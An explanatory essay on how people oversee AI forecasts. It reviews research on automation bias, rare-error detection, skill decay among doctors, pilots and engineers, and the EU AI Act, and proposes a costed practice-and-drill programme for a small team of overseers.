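In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished between missing an event because a computer aid doesn't report it and following the aid's wrong advice. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some of them with an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, the students using it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it. An overseer checking an AI's forecast about a merger could make the first mistake by never asking about a regulator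 that the AI didn't mention, and the second by believing the AI's report that a regulator has approved the merger without opening the ruling.

People also miss rare things when no machine is advising them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

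Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

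People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but fewer errors get through in total, so this is no reason to prefer a worse forecaster. By Wolfe's figures, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if half the images contained one, but only 3 if 1% did.

### Where attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that attention affects both whether people miss problems and whether they follow a machine's wrong advice. When several tasks compete, people attend less to the one that a machine seems to be handling. They may not look at the instrument that would reveal a problem, or may look at it and barely take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these mistakes among experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent them. If they are right, an overseer will gain more from rearranging the work than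 from trying to concentrate harder.

According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching visually for rare targets look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, unlike the brief signals in older tests of alertness. An AI's list of sources also stays on the screen, so an overseer's main risk is ending the search too soon.

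### Evidence from newer AI tools

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that automation bias persists with new AI tools. People caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. An overseer might similarly notice a misprinted date in a forecast about colds, but miss that the AI had counted the number of people who catch colds instead of the number of colds.

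Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong figures instead of three correct ones. Participants who had to correct any figure they rejected let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others.

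This experiment is weak evidence about rare errors, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Scepticism helps when more than half the suggestions are wrong, but it could produce mostly false alarms when only 2% are.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a DNA test. Of the 560 AI-aided answers, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong when the AI was wrong, and 29 changed from wrong to right when the AI was right.

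The AI still brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. A ten-second countdown raised the average error of overturned answers from 19 to 28 percentage points, but didn't make such answers more common. No experts repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. The AI made substantial errors on about half the images, which makes it much less reliable than a good forecaster.

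### Following bad advice or rejecting good advice

Ignoring a machine that is right can be just as harmful. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

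The figures for rejected advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets did five easier trials each, and about four in nine came with AI advice, so roughly 524 trials had advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

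The difference between cadets and the public in following bad advice is more credible, but training may not explain it. The cadets changed their answers less often in general, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that people can undervalue a good system. The researchers showed 577 people an AI's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then had people bid for the chance to use the AI on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the AI kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people undervalued the best version most. Some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to instruct it. Mistakes on easy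 diagrams did not reduce the bids significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

Several conditions affect which mistake is more common:

- **Who answers first.** People who have already committed to an answer, as in the West Point experiment, have something to defend. People who see the machine's answer first may never form their own.
- **Workload.** Competing tasks make people worse at noticing a machine's failures, and the pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure.
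- **Knowledge of AI.** *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable.
- **Expertise in the task.** *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work, perhaps because they had more reason to check.

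If a forecaster is right 98% of the time, an overseer sees 49 sound forecasts for every bad one. An overseer who becomes slightly more suspicious of every forecast could therefore do more harm than good by rejecting sound ones.

### Why errors in forecasts stay hidden

Opening a suitcase shows whether it contains a gun, but a forecast is harder to judge, even after the outcome is known. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 mergers a 70% chance of closing on time. That figure is right for 980 of them, but for the other 20 the AI has missed a regulator's letter and the right figure is 28%.

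About 294 of the sound forecasts and about 14 of the bad ones will be followed by a late merger. An overseer who investigated every late merger would open 308 cases to find 14 bad forecasts. The other six bad forecasts would look like successes because those mergers closed on time.

Outcomes also arrive late. If mergers take six months to resolve, an overseer who stops checking properly in January may see no sign of the lapse until July, when another 120 forecasts have already gone through.

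It is therefore better to define a serious error by what was wrong with the forecast when the AI made it, which lets an overseer find errors without waiting for the outcome. A missed letter, a false report or a misread deadline counts as an error even if the outcome happens to match the forecast.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a reviewer reads the same 1,000 forecasts, catches 70% of the 20 bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The reviewer raises 14 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only one alarm in eight is correct, even though the reviewer is quite good at both catching bad forecasts and passing good ones. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

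| Reviewer | Bad forecasts caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 5% | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Catches 40%, wrongly flags 5% | 8 | 49 | 14% |

The reviewer should therefore check a flagged forecast before changing it. If the reviewer changed every flagged forecast from 70% to 28%, seven sound forecasts would get worse for each bad one that improved, all by the same amount. Suppose instead that the reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flag searching for the missing fact, and that these searches confirm 90% of the real errors and clear 95% of the false alarms. The reviewer would then correct about 13 bad forecasts and wrongly change about five sound ones. The searches would take 37 hours, compared with 333 for checking all 1,000 forecasts.

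The last row shows what may happen when a reviewer gets tired of false alarms and raises fewer flags. The reviewer misses 12 bad forecasts instead of six, even though the change feels like an improvement and a slightly larger share of the flags are right. A manager who judges reviewers only by how often their flags prove correct would encourage this change.

### Remedies that have disappointed

The easiest remedy is to warn overseers that the machine can be wrong. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained people to recognise automation bias. The training made them less likely to follow wrong advice from an automated aid, but no better at noticing problems the aid did not flag. Two-person crews missed as many of these problems as people working alone.

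Explanations can also backfire. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that language models state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and that citations and a confident tone make them seem authoritative. A well-written account of why a merger will close on time may make an overseer less likely to look for the letter.

Researchers have tried many ways of making people search more thoroughly for rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that failed, including forced delays, splitting the image in two and using an eye tracker to show people where they had not looked. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Studies of adding a second searcher have produced conflicting results.

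Rewards have had mixed results. The bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment did not help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but that a target's frequency affected detection more than its reward did.

The AI could also withhold its answer on some cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives. An overseer who lets an AI choose which of its forecasts need review should therefore also review some of the others.

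### Remedies worth their cost

The times in this table are illustrations for an overseer who handles twenty forecasts a month.

| Remedy | Evidence | Extra time a month |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's number | Helped in an experiment with everyday decisions | 40 minutes |
| Accountability for accuracy | Helped in a flight simulation | 100 minutes, to record reasons |
| Planted errors | Helped in visual search, with doubts about how widely | 1 hour, for two errors |
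| Random audits | Little direct evidence, but they measure what others miss | 2 hours, for one audit |
| Fewer but deeper reviews | Indirect, from flight simulation | None |

In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, but did not eliminate it. People disliked the methods that worked best, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. An overseer who makes their own forecast first should still change the AI's forecast only when a specific fact justifies it.

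**Accountability.** In another flight simulation, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer mistakes of both kinds. People who oversee forecasts should be accountable for how well they check them rather than for the outcome. A colleague could ask which documents the overseer opened and why those were enough.

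**Planted errors.** Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of ordinary screens contained a T. When 50 screens with a known T were added to 250 ordinary ones, and students got immediate feedback on the added screens, they found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with hardly any false alarms. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners at once when they have found one. For an overseer, two planted errors a month would raise the share of forecasts with a serious error from 2% to about 11%. The overseer would also learn immediately whether they had caught a planted error, which isn't possible with real forecasts.

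The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for two different targets, the planted screens mainly helped them find the target that appeared on those screens more often. Eye tracking showed that students had learned to look towards things resembling that target, rather than to search more thoroughly. A company that plants only reports about the wrong company may do little to help its overseers notice missing letters.

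Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, though planting cases could still be worthwhile if it costs less than a second reader. Nobody seems to have tested planted errors on people who review AI forecasts. Anyone who tries it would need to remove the errors before a decision-maker sees the forecast.

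Planted errors also measure how much an overseer misses, as they do for an AI checker. If an overseer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 57% and 83%. At two planted errors a month, one person would need more than two years to see 50, but a team of five could reach 50 in five months by pooling its results.

**Random audits.** Overseers can pick unflagged forecasts at random and check them thoroughly. This is a poor way to catch rare errors. If 1% of unflagged forecasts contain a serious error, fifty audits have only about a 40% chance of finding one. Audits are better for testing whether the error rate is higher than the organisation assumes. About 300 audits without a serious error would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

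**Fewer but deeper reviews.** Participants in the 1993 flight simulation caught the system's failures very well when they had nothing else to do. An overseer could set aside an uninterrupted hour for one forecast instead of glancing at ten between meetings. Say overseers use the warning signs of an unusual case to select 100 of the 1,000 forecasts, and these contain 10 of the 20 serious errors. The reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound forecasts would then raise 16 alarms. Seven of them, or nearly half, would be correct, compared with one in eight when reviewing all 1,000.

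The drawback is that ten errors remain among the 900 forecasts nobody reads closely. The reviewer could use the hours saved to examine each of the other 100 for longer and perhaps find nine of the errors there instead of seven, but that would not reveal the ten in the 900. Some of the saved time should therefore go to random audits of the 900, and to any forecast in that group on which a high-stakes decision depends.

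It may also help for overseers to ask themselves "Which claim would I least like to defend?" instead of "Is anything wrong?", because they can't just answer no and move on. When researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. Becker and colleagues note that the problem returned once people had to decide whether the chosen item really was a target. Overseers can check the weakest claim against its source without first deciding whether it is wrong.

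## Keeping the skills in practice and testing them

An overseer who spends a quiet hour on one forecast will still miss the regulator's letter if they no longer know that regulators send such letters. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating ordinary work also removes the practice that prepares people for the machine's failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the point to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for this claim is mixed.

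### Doctors who use AI some of the time

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. In late 2021 four Polish centres began using an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The doctors had it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

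All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully removed. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and a doctor who hurries on days without AI will find fewer growths without having lost any skill. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

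A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
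| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, however, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in examinations without AI, according to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). But it took place at a single centre, and the AI's developers were among the researchers.

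Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may disappear once people go back to working without AI. This would only partly reassure overseers, who may have to work without the AI at short notice.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that studies have not yet shown how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. Research on an older tool, the calculator, is a reason for optimism. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. But they add that AI might be different because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

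### What pilots kept and what they lost

Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues studied how prolonged use of automation affects airline pilots. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots remained good at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture was "flat-out intellectual work".

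Nearly all of an overseer's work is of this second kind. An overseer tracking a merger has to remember which approvals are still missing and notice when one is late, but an AI that summarises the case each morning makes that unnecessary. Casner and colleagues thought pilots' mental skills might depend on how actively they stayed engaged while the automation was flying. An overseer could stay engaged by trying to predict what each summary will contain before opening it.

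Long experience may not preserve a skill. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted the precision of a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. This also suggests that hand-flying skills are less durable than Casner's results imply.

### Learning with AI at hand

A new overseer may never acquire the skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

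How people used the assistant seemed to matter. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the seven engineers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who let it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after a task everyone had to finish as fast as possible, and a company that gave trainees more time might see a smaller gap.

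Professional Go players had the opposite experience. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared, and that the players tried more moves nobody had played before. The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but many professionals were training with them.

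Go players still choose every move in a match, and they can use a program to check within seconds how good each one was. An overseer who only reads forecasts gets neither the practice nor the feedback. Making a forecast before seeing the AI's and then comparing the two would restore some of that practice, but today's AI forecasters give less reliable feedback than Go programs because they are only about as good as the best people. An overseer who learns to match the AI's number may also learn its mistakes, and would then be less able to catch them. It is safer to compare the evidence that the overseer and the AI each found, and to score their forecasts once the outcome is known.

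### Which skills need forecasting practice

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the skills of people who oversee AI forecasts fade, so the middle column of this table is inferred from evidence about pilots, doctors and engineers.

| Skill | What disuse probably does | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a Brier score | It fades but returns in an afternoon | No practice needed |
| Tracing a claim to its source | The habit lapses sooner than the ability | Checking any real sources |
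| Knowing what a regulator's letter means | The knowledge goes out of date and takes years to rebuild | Working on mergers |
| Judging how far a fact should move a probability | It fades, as other mental skills do | Making forecasts and scoring them |
| Noticing what a forecast has left out | It fades once someone else always sets out the case | Studying a case before reading the AI's account |

Only the last two skills require people to keep forecasting or do something close to it. Someone could trace sources very well without ever having given a probability. But an overseer who has to decide whether a letter should lower a forecast from 70% to 54% or to 28% needs to have made such judgments before and seen how they turned out.

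### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Organisations may let these skills decline for sensible reasons. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker, such as a second AI that searches forecasts for mistakes, to check work. The organisation decides how much to spend on keeping the people skilled.

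The model adds up three sources of evidence: what anyone could see without special training, human skill (*K*) and the checker (*G*). If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 0.25 is the evidence available to anyone, and 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms. When the checker fails, *G* drops to zero.

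Extra evidence is worth less when there is already a lot of it. With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), raising human skill from 0.48 to 5.12 increases detection from 53% to 87%. With a strong checker (*G* = 16), the same increase raises detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%. An organisation with the strong checker therefore cuts its training budget, because on an ordinary day training adds almost nothing to detection.

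The next table shows the model's results when each organisation chooses the cheapest combination of training, practice and errors. All of these results are simulated, with parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
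| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, and its total costs are lower, so it is not being careless. But during failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens during the failures. A charity could put off its grants for a month, but a government expecting a flood could not wait.

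Organisations that bear only part of the harm from their mistakes keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. A consultancy that sells forecasts to clients might be in this position.

The decision also depends on how long failures last. A checker that is down 20% of the time might have many short failures or a few long ones. If failures tend to last, training is worth less while the checker works and more once it has stopped, so an organisation minimising its costs will put off some training until a failure has begun.

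Training that starts only when the checker fails may come too late. In an example from Gan and Gan, an organisation needs one unit of skill to meet its detection target, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. If it starts with exactly one unit, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73 units while it waits, so it misses the target in all three periods. To meet the target throughout, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods, the organisation has to start with *q*^−(*L* − 1) times the skill it needs. It can start with less if training is already under way when the checker fails.

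A minimum standard may be cheap by comparison. If an organisation in the model bears all the harm from its errors, requiring it to always be able to detect at least 50% of them adds nothing to its costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. If it bears only 30% of the harm, the same requirement raises its costs with all three checkers, because it would otherwise keep too little skill.

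The model makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. If an overseer who knows mergers gets more out of the checker's warnings than a novice does, a better checker could make that knowledge more valuable. The second is that everyone knows when the checker has failed. An outage is easy to notice, and a company can often switch to another service. A checker that still runs but was never trained on the new merger rules is more dangerous, because nobody will declare a failure. Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker alone, on fresh cases from current work, to find out when it has stopped being reliable.

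### How people learn to forecast

Less than an hour of training can make people measurably better forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not during four years of tournaments for the US intelligence agencies. The training covered habits such as starting from a base rate, averaging several estimates and looking for reasons to doubt one's first answer. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training.

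For someone who scores 0.20, a 6–11% improvement is a change of 0.012 to 0.022. A company would need roughly 160 to 540 resolved questions to confirm that gain among its own staff, so relying on the trial makes more sense. But the trial tested only people's own forecasts, so it doesn't show whether they became better at finding faults in a machine's.

Calibration exercises are simpler. People answer factual questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and see how often they were right at each level of confidence. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. An overseer could therefore do just one session a year, preferably with questions about mergers if their work involves mergers. Such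 practice is useful for guesses that can't be taken from an AI's track record, like the donor's 20% chance that AI will greatly speed up medical research.

Harford reports that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments also tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasts require an open mind. Harford also argues that part of a forecast's value lies in making it, much as students learn from writing an essay and not from having one written for them. An organisation that buys all its forecasts loses the meeting where its experts and managers argue about what could go wrong, unless it holds that meeting before anyone looks at the AI's forecast.

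### Rules that require practice

Some industries don't leave practice to individual judgment. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for two of them:

- A nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Every operator also takes an annual operating test and rehearses specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.
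- An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

Both rules count practice, but only the test shows whether the practice has worked. Manual flying by airline pilots shows what happens when practice isn't even counted. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often they did.

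European law is much less specific about overseers of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't specify how people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. Mitchell and colleagues add that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do all this at every decision.

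The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should check the current text of Article 113 before planning around either timetable. Forecasts about mergers or colds would probably not count as high-risk, but a forecast of whether a particular borrower will default could.

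### A programme for a team of five

The following programme is modelled on the reactor operators' combination of regular practice, testing and supervised return to duty. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose five overseers handle a hundred AI forecasts a month, 2% of them contain a serious error, and a second AI helps with the checking.

| Activity | Amount for each overseer | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
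| Unaided forecasts | Two a month, scored when they resolve | 2 |
| Discussion of scores and reasons | Once a month | 0.5 |
| Planted errors in ordinary work | Two a month | 1 |
| Drill without the checking AI | 20 cases a quarter, ten with a planted error | 2.3 |
| **Total** | | **5.8** |

**Unaided forecasts.** Twice a month, each overseer chooses a current question that will resolve within a few months, spends an hour on it without AI, and writes down a probability with reasons. This gives them regular practice in finding evidence, weighing it and later discovering what they missed. Twenty-four forecasts a year are far too few to rank the overseers, so nobody should use the scores for that. No study shows that two a month is enough, but the team can start there and adjust the number if its drill results rise or fall.

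In a drill, each overseer spends a day checking 20 forecasts with the second AI switched off. The error-free forecasts can be ones that someone has already audited. The team should record false alarms as well as misses, since a person who flags everything will catch every error. Comparing the share of errors an overseer catches in the drill with the share of planted errors they catch in ordinary work helps explain a poor result. Someone who catches 80% in the drill but 50% in ordinary work probably has a problem with attention, because errors are much rarer in ordinary work, while someone who catches 50% in both needs training.

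Once a year the team should also work without the AI forecaster. It could pick five real decisions and work out which could wait, which it could settle with a simple base rate, and which would need an outside expert. The team may find that it needs fewer skills than it thought.

Suppose 20 in every thousand forecasts contain a serious error and an organisation can tolerate missing six of them, so it sets a minimum detection rate of 70% in drills, with no more than 10% false alarms. If the team loses 5% of its skill a month without practice and new training takes six months to help, Gan and Gan's formula implies that the team must start at about 77% to stay above 70% until the training takes effect.

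The five overseers see 100 planted errors in two quarters of drills. A team whose true detection rate is 77% would score below 70% only about 4% of the time, while a team that had slipped to 60% would do so about 97% of the time. A score below 70% is therefore a good reason to act. Until training takes effect, the team can flag more forecasts. In the model, a team that detects 70% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate would detect about 83% if it accepted a 20% false-alarm rate, though it would have twice as many false alarms to investigate.

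One named person who is not a reviewer should plant the errors, keep a list of them and remove them before anyone acts on the forecasts. Another should have the authority to stop a decision when the reviewers disagree, and should also take part in the drills. This second role is easy to overlook. Between 2024 and 2025, a large machine-learning conference more than doubled its number of reviewers, but the number of papers per area chair, who weighs the reviewers' reports, rose from 11.6 to 14.1. Each job needs a deputy. An overseer who has missed a quarter's practice should have a colleague check their next ten reviews.

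### What it costs and who can do without it

The programme takes the five overseers a combined 29 hours or so a month. They also need 320 planted errors a year, 200 for the drills and 120 for ordinary work. At 15 minutes each, writing these takes about seven more hours a month. The total is about 36 hours a month, or 4.5% of the team's working time. At $100 an hour, that costs around $43,000 a year.

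The team handles 1,200 forecasts a year, of which 24 contain a serious error. If the programme kept the detection rate at 70% when it would otherwise have fallen to 50%, the team would catch about five more errors a year, at roughly $9,000 each. That is cheap for a company deciding on mergers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but too expensive for one that uses forecasts only for routine stock orders. If the second AI would have caught most of those errors anyway, each extra one costs much more to catch, and the main reason to pay for the programme is to keep the team ready in case the second AI starts missing them.

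Some organisations can do without most of the programme. A foundation that can postpone its grants doesn't need people who could take over from the AI immediately. A company doesn't need them either if it has a second checking system that uses different sources and a different model, and has tested that the two systems don't miss the same errors. Small organisations could share one trained reviewer, as long as that person could come at short notice and a failure wouldn't leave them all needing help at once. A donor who makes one large gift in a decade has too few forecasts to practise on, and would do better to hire someone who checks forecasts every week.
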